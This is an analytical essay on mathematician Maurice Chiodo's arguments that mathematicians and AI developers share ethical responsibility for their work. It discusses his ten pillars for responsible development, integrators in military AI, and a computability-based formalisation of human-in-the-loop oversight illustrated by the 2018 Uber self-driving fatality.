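# Maurice Chiodo on the Responsibilities of AI Developers

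## Chiodo's work and his case that mathematics carries ethical duties

Maurice Chiodo is a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who argues that people who do mathematical work share responsibility for its effects. He is an Assistant Research Professor at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. In 2016 he began Ethics in Mathematics, a programme of teaching and research on ethical issues in mathematics and the technologies built on it. He and several co-authors have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence.

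Chiodo trained in pure mathematics. His Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy profile page, *Dr Maurice Chiodo*, lists two PhDs on computable problems in algebra, which dealt with how a little extra information can make an incomputable problem solvable. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the published notes to his lecture course, Chiodo (2026) traces his unease to his undergraduate years. He had learned the equation for nuclear diffusion and used it to calculate the smallest radius for a bomb, and he found it strange that the teaching did not address what such knowledge might lead to.

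Chiodo came to the Cambridge mathematics faculty as a postdoc in 2015. That October, on the day of the students' careers fair, he spent nine minutes at the end of a lecture asking the class to think about who might end up using their skills. The students applauded, and some later told other lecturers that the talk had lasted 25 minutes. Colleagues showed almost no interest in a seminar series on the subject, so he gave the first lecture himself, on 22 April 2016. He stayed in the faculty until 2019, taught at King's College until 2023, and now works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

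The course has run every year since, and took its present form of eight lectures in 2018. It is optional, has no exam and doesn't count towards a degree. A student society hosts it, so the faculty has no say over the content. Piers Bursill-Hall, who lectured on the history of mathematics at Cambridge for over 40 years, helped shape the early ideas. Dennis Müller joined in 2017 as an undergraduate and has co-written much of the later work. The research arm, the Ethics in Mathematics Project, dates from 2018.

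### Three claims against neutrality

Chiodo makes three claims: mathematicians' actions have consequences, mathematical products embody choices that favour some people over others, and mathematical training encourages ethical blind spots. Each could be true even if the others were false. He uses them to argue against the view, held by many mathematicians, that their subject is neutral because a theorem is either true or false and the user is to blame for any misuse.

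Chiodo's easiest claim to defend is that mathematicians' actions have consequences. In *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo and Clifton (2019) grant that "2 + 3 = 5" is an absolute truth, but add that it means nothing until somebody applies it to the world, and that the people who apply it are mathematically trained. Their test case comes from number theory, one of the purest fields of mathematics. They asked many mathematicians what a number theorist should do after finding a fast way to factorise large numbers, which would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. A typical answer was to publish at once. One mathematician, pressed on the collapse of online commerce that might follow, blamed the people who use RSA.

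In *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021), Müller, Chiodo and Franklin use the law of negligence to argue from the consequences of mathematics to the duties of mathematicians. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but he was still liable because a maker must take reasonable care to avoid harm that he can reasonably foresee. Failing to look for the harm is no excuse. Müller, Chiodo and Franklin apply this principle directly to products that mathematicians supply. They also accept that the duty weakens as effects become more distant, and that the ethical issues in pure research are "fewer and less urgent" because its effects are mostly remote and hard to predict.

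Chiodo and Clifton think mathematicians cannot leave this duty to someone else. A manager cannot redo the work of everyone in the team and so never fully understands its limits, and legislators act years after the technology has arrived. Chiodo and Clifton also reject the argument "if you don't do it, someone else will". It is logically equivalent to "if no one else does it, then you will", which hardly anyone would accept, and it assumes that the job will get done regardless. They reply that someone else only might do it, because skilled mathematicians are scarce. This is a decent reply to a bullying manager, but it is incomplete, because in a crowded field a replacement may well turn up. Chiodo concedes as much when students ask whether they should take a job in order to do it less harmfully than a colleague would. He says they have to judge case by case.

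Müller and Chiodo (2023) take the claim about embodied choices further in *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics*, which extends Langdon Winner's well-known argument that engineered objects have politics. They define politics as any action that involves or affects anyone, including a person's values and wishes. They argue that mathematics is full of human decisions about notation, axioms and what is worth proving, and that these decisions reflect somebody's wishes. They conclude that every mathematical product has politics, even "2+3=5", because writing it down means using one number system when others exist.

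The argument's weakness is that it depends almost entirely on its definition of "political". If anything that affects anyone is political, the conclusion follows in one step, and it does not distinguish a line of arithmetic from an algorithm that decides prison sentences. Müller and Chiodo partly admit this when they call their thesis "extremely benign and radical". It is benign because it implies no judgement of any particular piece of mathematics.

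A narrower claim, that products built with mathematics embody choices, has much better support, and even someone who thinks theorems are neutral can accept it. In 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades instead. Chiodo explains that teachers ranked their pupils in each subject, and Ofqual fitted the ranking to the grades the school's pupils had earned over the previous three years. For statistical reasons, groups of fewer than five pupils kept their teachers' predictions, which were on average much higher than the calculated grades. Private schools had many more of these small groups, so the choice of cut-off favoured them. About 39% of calculated grades were one grade below the teacher's prediction and 3% were two below. After four days of public anger, the government withdrew all the calculated grades.

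### The oil pipe

Chiodo's main evidence for the claim about training is a classroom problem he takes from the mathematician Bonnie Shulman. Students must find the optimal path for a pipe between an oil rig at sea and a refinery on a straight shoreline.

Anyone who has taken a calculus course will recognise it. Say the rig is *d* kilometres offshore, the refinery is *s* kilometres along the coast, and pipe costs *w* per kilometre under water and *g* per kilometre on the ground. If the pipe comes ashore *x* kilometres along, the total cost is

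w√(d² + x²) + g(s − x)

and this is smallest where x/√(d² + x²) = g/w. If underwater pipe costs twice as much as pipe on land, the pipe should land about 0.58*d* along the coast (provided the refinery is at least that far away).

Chiodo deliberately leaves out some of the distances and costs, and students almost always ask for them. They seldom ask what is in the water or on the shore, though the cheapest route may not be the best if it crosses a coral reef or comes ashore at a school. Most of the students decide to minimise cost before they do any calculus, without noticing that they have made a decision. One student, told about the reef, objected, "But then this is not a mathematics problem". Chiodo replies that nobody had said it was, and that the task was to plan a pipe. In some years students raced each other to the solution, though he had offered no prize.

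He attributes this to repetition. By his estimate, a student has worked through about 5,000 higher-level exercises by the end of a mathematics degree, nearly all of which supply exactly the information needed. Someone who has found *x* that many times without asking why may go on doing so at work. He adds that the habits of a good mathematician have a bad side outside mathematics, because filtering out what is irrelevant to the calculation can mean filtering out what matters to the people affected. He compares mathematicians with the English longbowmen at Agincourt in 1415, who trained from boyhood to hit distant targets, had no code of chivalry, and carried out Henry V's order to kill the prisoners when the knights would not.

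The archers example is only an illustration and proves nothing about mathematicians, and Chiodo allows that social class probably played a part. The oil pipe example is better evidence, but it is still a teacher's recollection of volunteers in his own course, with no comparison group. Engineers or economists might also use calculus, particularly when a mathematics lecturer asks them for an "optimal" path. Chiodo's closest collaborator, Müller, acknowledges the gap in *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022), where he notes that only a little work has examined why belief in neutrality is so widespread and calls further research urgent.

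### Levels of engagement

In a 2018 discussion paper, *Four Levels of Ethical Engagement*, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall sorted mathematicians' responses to all this into four levels and a zeroth. Chiodo restates them in the *Primer*:

- **Level 0:** believing there is no ethics in mathematics.
- **Level 1:** realising that there is, and adjusting one's own work. This can mean asking who is paying or where the data came from. At the extreme it means whistleblowing.
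- **Level 2:** speaking out to other mathematicians, for example by teaching or writing.
- **Level 3:** taking a seat "at the tables of power", as Cédric Villani, a winner of the Fields Medal, did when he ran for public office in France.
- **Level 4:** calling out other people's bad mathematics. The Royal Statistical Society did this in the case of Sally Clark, whom a court had wrongly convicted of murdering her two children on flawed statistical evidence.

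Chiodo says that the levels measure how far an activity takes mathematicians away from their own mathematics, not how good they are as people, and that people can jump between levels in any order. That works for Levels 1 to 4. But Level 0 is defined by a belief that Chiodo thinks is false and says most mathematicians hold, so placing people there does seem to rate them poorly.

### Why an oath is not enough

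Calls for a mathematicians' version of the Hippocratic oath tend to follow disasters. An oath for financial modellers came out of the 2008 financial crisis, and the mathematician Hannah Fry called for a general one in 2019. Such oaths have a discouraging record. One for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, appeared in 2002 and had only 75 signatories by 2009.

Müller and colleagues took a version of the doctors' oath used by a third of US medical schools and checked, clause by clause, whether it could work for mathematicians. The first line, in which the new doctor enters a covenant with the profession, does not fit because mathematics has no body that admits or expels members. The idea of a patient does not carry over either. A doctor has a patient in the room whose interests are fairly clear, while a mathematician working on a search engine has an employer, advertisers,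 users and the people the advertisers target, whose interests conflict and most of whom the mathematician will never meet. Doctors also have years of ethics training and a disciplinary system, of which the oath is a short reminder. This is why Chiodo thinks doctors swear the oath because they are ethical, and not the other way round.

He would therefore build the supports first: mission statements in universities and companies, ethics teaching in every mathematics degree, an international code that prioritizes the public interest, and a complaints procedure with published findings. An oath would then be the natural last step. Chiodo makes a good case that an oath is insufficient, but a much weaker case that it is *necessary*, as his heading puts it. His argument doesn't rule out a profession that behaves well with a code and no oath, and in 2021 he and his co-authors recommended a code but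 not an oath.

### Kossak's objection

Roman Kossak, a logician who worked at the City University of New York, read the 2018 paper and placed himself at Level 0. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall had described mathematicians as publicity-shy, uncomfortable in committees and poorly prepared for public argument about ethics or politics. In *Is There Ethics in Mathematics?*, Kossak (2025) calls this description "cartoonish and false".

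He answers it with examples of people he knew. Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him model theory, helped found the Warsaw-area branch of the Solidarity trade union, was interned for a year under martial law, and later served twice as Poland's defence minister. Andrzej Zarach, who taught him set theory, could not get an academic job in Warsaw because of his politics and later organised underground information services. In 1971 a group of logicians set up a rival conference in Denmark because NATO was funding the one in Cambridge.

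These examples are relevant only to the claim about training, not to the other two. Warsaw's mathematics department was a centre of dissent, which would be surprising if years of abstract mathematics dulled the conscience. Still, Kossak picked his cases from a country where politics was hard to avoid, and he allows that such people may not be a majority. Opposing a government is also different from asking what one's own mathematics does. The Danish conference is the most awkward case for Chiodo, because the logicians there were asking who pays for mathematics and why, which is what he wants from people at Level 1.

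Kossak's strongest argument is that mathematics has no ethical issues of its own that general ethics would not cover, because society at large gives ethics its meaning and no profession shapes it. He is probably right that the principles are general, since Müller and colleagues took theirs from a court case about ginger beer. But applying them takes specific training. To see that a cut-off at five pupils favours private schools, one has to understand the grading model, and the people who understand it are the ones who built it. Chiodo describes his course in similar terms. He calls it applied ethics, teaches no ethical theory, and aims to help students identify problems more than solve them.

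Kossak doubts that any course can make people behave well. He says they learn that by watching others. Chiodo partly agrees, because he thinks students pick up their lecturers' values along with the theorems, but the two disagree about what the lecturers are passing on.

Chiodo and Clifton gave the best reply to the charge of caricature before it was made. They wrote in 2019 that most mathematicians they had met would baulk at acting unethically, but failed to recognise that mathematical work could have unethical effects. They also quote Michael Giles, then head of mathematics at Oxford, who said in 2018 that twenty years earlier he would have called ethics irrelevant to mathematicians. In the *Primer*, Chiodo attributes Level 0 to teaching and the abstract nature of the work, not to temperament. He also suggests that mathematicians often quarrel because some care most about the subject,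 others about its community and others about society. This picture of mathematicians is kinder than the one Kossak attacked. Chiodo still asserts that most mathematicians are at Level 0, though both he and Kossak, who denies it, rely on their own experience.

Pritchard (2026), in *Mathematics and Ethics*, shares Chiodo's aims but agrees with Kossak on the facts. Drawing on workshops with around 170 students, he reports that widespread resistance to the idea that mathematics involves values "has not been my own experience". The resistance he has met often comes from people who think mathematics already has values and suspect someone of covertly adding others. He finds it strongest among those who have lived under totalitarian regimes. Telling them that "2+3=5" is political seems unlikely to persuade them, and Pritchard thinks grading their level of ethical engagement doesn't work either. He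 would start from a concrete situation and ask what they would do.

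## What he says AI developers are responsible for

Chiodo's argument about AI developers is spread over several lectures and co-authored papers. A reconstruction of it needs four premises, though the list and the numbering are not his:

1. AI systems embody mathematical choices.
2. Those choices affect people in ways that later users may be unable to see or reverse.
3. Anyone who makes a choice with foreseeable effects shares responsibility for them.
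4. Managers, users and lawmakers cannot take over the whole duty, because they lack the technical understanding.

If all four are true, developers share responsibility for what their systems do and cannot pass all of it to someone else. Other people may also be at fault, perhaps more than the developers.

### Where the premises come from

The claim that AI systems embody choices does not depend on the dispute over whether theorems are neutral. In the *Primer*, Chiodo says that somebody has to pick the training data and the cost function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. Two teams with the same data can therefore build different systems for the same purpose, so he objects when developers announce what "the data says". His example is a soap dispenser that worked for white hands, but worked for a black hand only when someone put a piece of white towel on the palm. He suspects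 that the developers had trained it mostly on white hands, in which case more pictures of white hands would not have helped.

People using that dispenser could at least see it fail. Chiodo worries more about systems whose failures stay hidden. A judge is unlikely to question a risk score as they would a witness, and a large language model can have around a trillion parameters. He adds a theorem from his own field, computability, that no program can determine for every piece of code whether it computes *n* + 1. The proof takes any program P and constructs a new program that runs P on the input *n*, ignores the result and returns *n* + 1. The new program computes *n* + 1 for every *n* only if P always finishes, and no general method can tell whether it does. The theorem is correct but less relevant to AI than it seems, because a trained network goes through a fixed number of steps for each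 output and so always finishes. People can't check such a network because it is too large.

Chiodo supports his claim about responsibility with a court case as well as the law of negligence. Two psychologists, James Mitchell and John Jessen, designed interrogation techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding, under a contract worth $180 million. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union sued them on behalf of two former prisoners and the estate of a third, who had died in custody. The psychologists had not interrogated the two survivors, but a judge let the case go to trial, and the parties settled in 2017. Chiodo calls the techniques algorithms, and uses the case to answer students who think only the user of an algorithm can be accountable. He also cites the EU AI Act, which imposes duties on the "provider" of an AI system even if the provider never uses it. Fines can reach €35 million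 or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Neither example does much to show that an employed developer is liable. Mitchell and Jessen ran their own company and knew what the techniques were for, and a settlement sets no precedent. Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. That is normally a company, and its engineers do not pay the fine. Chiodo's moral point can still hold, because he distinguishes moral accountability from criminal and civil accountability. But the law he cites better supports a duty on companies than on their staff.

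Chiodo argues that managers cannot do the job alone. A manager with a humanities background may understand the social consequences but miss a flaw in the model. One promoted from the technical team understands the model but has usually had no more ethics training than the people they manage. Even someone with both skills, whom Chiodo calls the "magic manager", would not have time to check the work of five or ten people. Users tend to defer to the computer, and the people who draft laws often have no mathematical training. Chiodo concludes that developers must at least start the process, and thinks that someone who is "5% ethics, 95% mathematics" would already make a difference. This is a good argument for involving developers, though not for leaving the judgement to them. Chiodo tells them to seek help from managers and others once they have spotted a problem.

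### The ten pillars

To help developers decide what to do, Chiodo and Müller (2023) offer ten groups of questions, or "pillars", in *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works*, arranged roughly in the order a project unfolds. They want to improve on frameworks that only list desirable outcomes. Chiodo compares such a framework to giving a mathematician a differential equation and saying that any function that satisfies it will do.

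A predictive policing tool from his lectures shows how the questions work. The company PredPol patented an algorithm that forecasts where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. One part of its model comes from seismology and treats crimes as random events that set off further crimes nearby, like aftershocks. The other part comes from chemistry and treats criminals as substances that drive a reaction and police as substances that inhibit it. It assumes that visible disorder attracts more crime, a theory known as "broken windows" that is disputed in criminology.

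The worst problem is in the data. Police records include crimes that the public reported and crimes that officers saw, and officers see more crime where there are more officers. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one starts with 11 recorded incidents and the other with 10. The police send their only patrol to the district with more records, where it sees one crime a day, and nobody reports anything. The count goes to 12 against 10, then 13 against 10, and the patrol never visits the other district. PredPol set its parameters from the previous 180 days of data, so after six months the second district would seem to have no crime. Reports from the public would weaken the effect in a real city, but Chiodo cites research by Ensign and colleagues which found that PredPol's hot spots get hotter and its cold spots colder. Earthquake forecasters avoid the problem because they have seismographs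 everywhere.

Here is how the ten pillars might apply to such a tool. The application is an illustration, not an audit by Chiodo and Müller.

1. **Deciding whether to begin.** Developers ask who is paying, who gains and loses, and whether something other than mathematics would reduce crime as well. They also put a named person in charge.
2. **Diversity and perspectives.** A team of mathematicians may not know that the broken windows theory is in dispute. It needs a criminologist, and preferably someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood.
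3. **Handling data and information.** The team finds out how each record originated, and whether the law allows this use of it.
4. **Data manipulation and inference.** It writes down that officers' own observations depend on where they patrol, and tests how far this distorts the totals.
5. **The mathematisation of the problem.** It asks what the earthquake model leaves out, and what the tool should optimise. Recorded crime is easy to count, but residents may care more about safety or about how often police stop them.
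6. **Communicating and documenting your work.** Police commanders need to know that the map shows where officers are likely to record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.
7. **Falsifiability and feedback loops.** The forecast changes the patrols, and the patrols change the data that would test the forecast. The team could leave out officers' own observations, or send some patrols to places chosen at random.
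8. **Explainable and safe mathematics.** Can an officer find out why the tool flagged a street? Somebody also has to monitor it after the sale and be able to correct it quickly.
9. **Mathematical artefacts have politics.** The team considers how the public will see the tool. More than 1,500 mathematicians signed a petition about predictive policing that called for a boycott of work with police departments.
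10. **Emergency response strategies.** If the tool turns out to be biased, who withdraws it, who tells the public, and how do the police plan the next day's patrols?

A team that answered these questions honestly would probably discover the loop while examining its data, well before the first sale. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and a company with a signed contract has a strong incentive to accept a weak answer. CSER's *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works*, a guide to the pillars, calls them "a tool, and not an automaton". It advises the whole team to use them throughout a project and warns against saving them for a safety review at the end.

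### When nobody can check the answer

In *What on Earth is Ethical Maths?*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Chiodo explains why AI calls for special care. People trust mathematics partly because of its success in physics, where a wrong calculation is exposed when a bridge collapses. But if an algorithm rates a prisoner as likely to reoffend and the prisoner is kept in jail, nobody can find out whether the prisoner would have reoffended if released. Chiodo says that AI is often "less scientific than standard science" yet has more authority because it is labelled as mathematics.

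He is right about the individual prisoner but overstates the problem for the system as a whole. ProPublica, a news organisation, checked the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, against what defendants in a Florida county later did. The *Primer* reports that the scores were right 61% of the time, and that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the charge of bias, but both sides could argue from data.

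AI advice on whether a state should go to war is a much harder case, because there aren't thousands of similar decisions to compare. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) contrast it with cryptography. Encryption has a clear goal, and it has failed if the enemy reads the message. Leaders who consult an AI system want good advice but may never learn whether they got it. If they strike first because the system classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, they cannot find out whether the attack would have come.

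*Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency* (Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht, 2024) is about the people who build such systems. It focuses on path dependency, in which early design choices narrow later ones until a small flaw is hard to undo. For example, a team might decide early on to treat any large troop movement as a sign of attack. Other teams would then set alarm levels and design displays around the resulting score, and by the time a minister saw a red warning, changing the original definition would mean rebuilding everything. Chiodo and his co-authors argue that states can avoid harmful path dependencies only by giving developers clear training, and they propose the ten pillars as the syllabus. The word "only" is too strong, because a government could also test the system independently, restrict what it advises on, or decide not to use it.

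The paper on integrators moves some of the responsibility away from developers. Integrators fit an AI system into an organisation's existing procedures and link the system's developers to its users. They may be project managers, lawyers or specialists in how people work with machines. They tell developers how officials will use the system, and make sure officials can interpret and question what it displays. Müller and colleagues think public debate neglects integrators. For example, NATO's summary of its AI strategy consistently discusses developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together.

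Müller and colleagues use historical examples to show why sound mathematics isn't enough. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. A year later the Japanese transmitted the full escort itinerary for Admiral Yamamoto's flight, and the Americans decrypted it and shot him down. Better training of the users might have prevented both. In 2025 US officials discussed an imminent military operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number. Müller and colleagues say that well-trained integrators would have caught the risk if anyone had involved them. But officials who start using a convenient app on their own have not asked for an integrator.

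This work complicates the claim that nobody else can take over the developers' duty. Integrators usually have both technical knowledge and military experience, so they can take over much of it. But they still depend on developers to tell them what the system cannot do, and the developers' earliest choices are the hardest to see from outside.

Chiodo was also one of the researchers on an Australian National University project on the subject, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Erskine (2025) prepared policy recommendations for the project in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, and a version went to the UN Secretary-General. Müller and colleagues' own recommendations focus on how governments should educate and employ integrators.

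### Do developers need more ethics training?

Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht justify their training programme by saying that many AI developers have only a "rudimentary ethical understanding" of their AI. However, Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 AI developers and found them largely aware of the ethical issues in their work but short of guidance on how to deal with them. Developers who agree to discuss ethics may be more thoughtful than their colleagues, and someone can know that bias is a problem without being able to find it in a particular model. Still, the interviews make it harder to blame ignorance. They support the practical half of Chiodo's programme, which gives developers questions to ask at each stage, better than the half that persuades them that ethical issues exist.

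On the podcast, Chiodo described an attitude he had met in mathematics departments: "I just do the mathematics, the rest is not my problem." He guessed that only 10 to 15% of mathematicians disagree with it. His guess may not apply to AI developers, who hear far more public argument about the effects of their work.

It is also unclear how much ethics training would change what developers build. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes a classroom study in which students explored a public collection of harms caused by AI. The students then answered a questionnaire about whether their motivation for the course had changed, which uses of machine learning now concerned them, and which values they considered most urgent. Their answers can show a change in attitude, but not whether anyone later built a different system. CSER describes the pillars as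 "tried-and-tested" in universities and industry, but does not compare products made with and without them. A proper test would give trained and untrained teams the same task and have outsiders examine the results.

### Many hands and unforeseen uses

Even a well-trained developer is usually one of hundreds of people who contribute to a system. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that it seems unfair to blame any one of them. Chiodo teaches the problem through a 2017 incident in which a developer allegedly took 40,000 pictures from the dating app Tinder to train a system to tell men from women. The developer posted them on Kaggle, a data science platform, where more than 300 people downloaded them. Chiodo asks his students to consider the developer, Tinder, Kaggle, the downloaders, Google (which supplied the learning algorithm), and the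 roughly 10,000 users in the pictures. He gives no verdict, because the legal answer depends on where everyone was and what damage they suffered.

Chiodo calls a person responsible if it is their job to prevent a harm, and accountable if they have to answer for it afterwards. Accountability is hard to assign when many people work on a system, but each of them still has a duty to look for problems in their own part of the work. In practice, a duty shared by a whole team can become nobody's duty, so the instruction to put a named person in charge is one of the most useful in the manifesto.

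General-purpose models are a more serious difficulty, because a duty to prevent foreseeable harm means little if nobody can foresee the uses. Older systems had a milder form of this problem. Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company behind COMPAS, said of the tool, "I wanted to stay away from the courts", yet judges came to use it in sentencing. That was surely predictable, since a judge who has a risk score is likely to look at it. A language model has too many possible uses for its developers to examine each one, and its interactions with other companies' algorithms are even harder to predict.

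Developers can still foresee *kinds* of use, such as military use. Müller and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a military integrates an off-the-shelf language model into its decision-making. Under the pillars, developers should also keep monitoring a system after release and check whether people have started using it for something new. For general-purpose models, this is probably the more realistic duty. But the company controls the usage records and decides who may buy access, and an individual engineer may see neither. The more general the model, the more responsibility falls on the company and the integrators who choose a use for it.

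Choosing a harmless project may not solve the problem either. Chiodo imagines a mathematician who refuses to build tools for spying on journalists but agrees to build them for spying on suspected tax evaders. The employer can then copy the tools to the journalist project without telling anyone. He calls this "faux choice".

### What refusing costs

Developers who object to a project often hear that someone else will do it. The *Primer* replies that mathematicians are scarce and that replacing one takes time. A replacement has to be found, hired and taught how the existing code works, which is hard if the old team has gone. Some projects have short deadlines, because a security flaw may be fixed or a new government may lose interest, so a long enough delay can have the same effect as a refusal. The argument about time works best for specialised projects that few people are qualified to do.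 It is much weaker at a large AI company, where other engineers already know the code. Scarcity also matters less where AI systems can do the work that an employee refuses.

Chiodo acknowledges that employees are under pressure to comply. Being fired costs someone at most their salary, he notes, but there is no limit to what an employer can offer them to stay. He mentions Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate who left the AI company Anthropic over fears about AI's threat to humanity. Resigning is easier for people with savings and other job offers, and when they leave, the company loses someone who was willing to object.

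Social pressure can silence people even when their jobs are safe. Chiodo cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which volunteers said which of three lines matched another in length after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. The volunteers were wrong about 32% of the time, compared with under 0.7% when people wrote their answers down without hearing anyone else's. Three people giving the wrong answer were enough to produce the full effect. Chiodo thinks small technical teams are therefore vulnerable, though matching lines among strangers is very different from arguing about a product with colleagues.

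In a variation on the experiment, the error rate fell to 5.5% when one other person in the room consistently gave the right answer. This fits Chiodo's advice that developers should organise before a dispute begins. He suggests that teams agree on what they will not build, or promise that if one member refuses a task, the others will too. He also recommends joining a union and saving enough money to be able to leave.

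## Who answers when a human supervises an AI system

A developer might hope to pass responsibility on to whoever supervises the finished system. Companies and lawmakers encourage this hope when they promise a human-in-the-loop, a person who takes part in or supervises an automated decision while the system is in use. But the phrase covers both a doctor who works through a diagnosis with a program and a clerk who clicks "approve" all day. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to distinguish these arrangements, then ask who should be responsible when one fails. Chiodo led the work, and his co-authors were Müller, Paul Siewert, Jean-Luc Wetherall, Zoya Yasmine and John Burden. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

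### The human as an oracle

Chiodo and colleagues start from the oracle machine, a standard idea in computability, Chiodo's field. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer, without any information about how the source found it. They treat the human supervisor as the oracle, who supplies answers to the program the developer writes.

A person described as an oracle can still be wrong. They may be tired, change their mind, or choose their moral outlook each day by flipping a coin. The developer can't control the answers and has to design the program to handle any of them.

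A question is a *real query* only if different answers can send the program down different paths, and those paths do not all have the same set of possible results. This excludes questions where the program ignores the answer or reaches the same result either way. An emergency stop doesn't count either, because otherwise anything with an off switch would qualify.

Whether a question is a real query can depend on the rest of the program. Suppose a program has to guess an integer *n*, which is the sum of two unknown integers *m* and *k*. Its first question is whether *m* is even. Whatever the answer, *n* could still be any integer, so this is not a real query. Its second question is whether *k* is even. The two answers together determine whether *n* is even, so the second question is a real query, but only because the program has already used the first.

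Counting real queries gives three set-ups, which the paper illustrates with a route planner for a car:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The planner shows the driver one route, and the driver can take it or ignore it. The program computes a *total function*, which means that the input alone determines the result. The person can only stop it.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, and the answer is the output. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. This is a *many-one reduction*: if *t* is the program's part of the work and *f* is the driver's, the result for an input *x* is *f*(*t*(*x*)).
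- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, and possibly no limit on the number. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when they are travelling, then what they need to bring, and so on, and each question can depend on the earlier answers. It might end by recommending the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday. This is a *Turing reduction*, in which the program can consult the oracle repeatedly and do more work after each answer.

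A system that asks one question and then does further work falls between the last two. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave such cases aside.

Turing reductions can solve more problems than many-one reductions can when the same person serves as the oracle. Each question also gives the person some idea of what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. The mathematics supports only the claim about which problems are solvable. Finding out whether people supervise better when they have more questions to answer would take experiments.

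### Twenty questions or a million options

The route planner also shows that the formal type is a poor guide to what a person can manage. Suppose the planner always asks the same 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether speed matters more than fuel, which looks like involved interaction. It could get the same information through an endpoint action, by listing every combination of answers and asking the driver to pick one. Most people can answer 20 questions in a few minutes, but the list would have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 options, too many for anyone to read. In theory the two designs are nearly equivalent, because the theory puts no limit on how much the oracle can read. Chiodo and colleagues accept this point and say that humans "do not operate like abstract oracles".

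A regulator therefore can't judge the quality of oversight from its type alone. Even determining the type is hard, because it requires examining everything the program might do. No general method can recognise a real query in an arbitrary program, for much the same reason that none can recognise the programs that compute *n* + 1. A company could also satisfy the definition in bad faith, because a query can count as real even if the system asks the supervisor "What is 1+1?", or asks a serious question and is programmed to do the opposite of the answer.

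In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead distinguish being *in* the loop from being *on* the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system cannot produce a decision without the person, they are *in* the loop and act as a "gate". If the system carries on by default and the person can only step in to change or prevent the result, they are *on* the loop and act as a "switch".

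Trivial monitoring includes both a clerk who must sign off every payment and a driver who watches over a self-driving car, when their only power is to stop the machine. If they both fall asleep, the payments stop but the car keeps going. For safety, this difference probably matters more than the number of real queries. But whether the machine must wait for a human does not distinguish a clerk who signs off a result from a driver who answers 20 questions to help produce it, so a designer would do well to use both distinctions.

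### Five kinds of failure

Between 2020 and 2022, one of the paper's authors sat on the ethics board of a programme for AI start-ups, advised more than 25 of them and ran in-depth workshops with three other companies. The developers understood technical failures well but tended to see everything else as the user's problem. Several times, they told the author that a failure would be down to human error and so was not their responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues responded by breaking "human error" down, and arrived at five categories of failure:

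1. **Machine components**, such as biased outputs or inputs that nobody expected.
2. **Process and workflow**, such as too little time to react or no real power to intervene.
3. **The human–machine interface**, such as an incomprehensible display or poor training.
4. **The human component**, such as fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.
5. **Exogenous circumstances**, meaning outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or a poor safety culture.

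They compared the list with existing research, but it was originally based on one adviser's experience, with no count of how often each failure occurred. The list works as a checklist but doesn't show which failures are most likely.

The fire at Notre-Dame in 2019 shows why the finer categories help. The cathedral's alarm system detected the fire and sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. The guard made a mistake, but better training or a more precise message might have prevented it.

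The paper's main example is a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Uber was testing the car with an employee at the wheel. She was supposed to hover her hands over the wheel without touching it, because touching it would switch off the self-driving mode. Chiodo and colleagues take most of their timings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

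| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator was looking down. |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian. Over the next 4.1 seconds it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". |
| 1.5 | The car first predicted a collision. |
| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | The car gave its first warning. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer. |

At 39 mph, the car's speed on impact, 0.2 seconds is about 3.5 metres of road.

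All five categories apply. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise a jaywalker. The warning came too late, after 19 minutes in which the operator had nothing to do. Nothing in the car prevented her from looking at her phone, and she was not watching the road. Uber also had a poor safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues add that the law held the operator liable, not the company. They use Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

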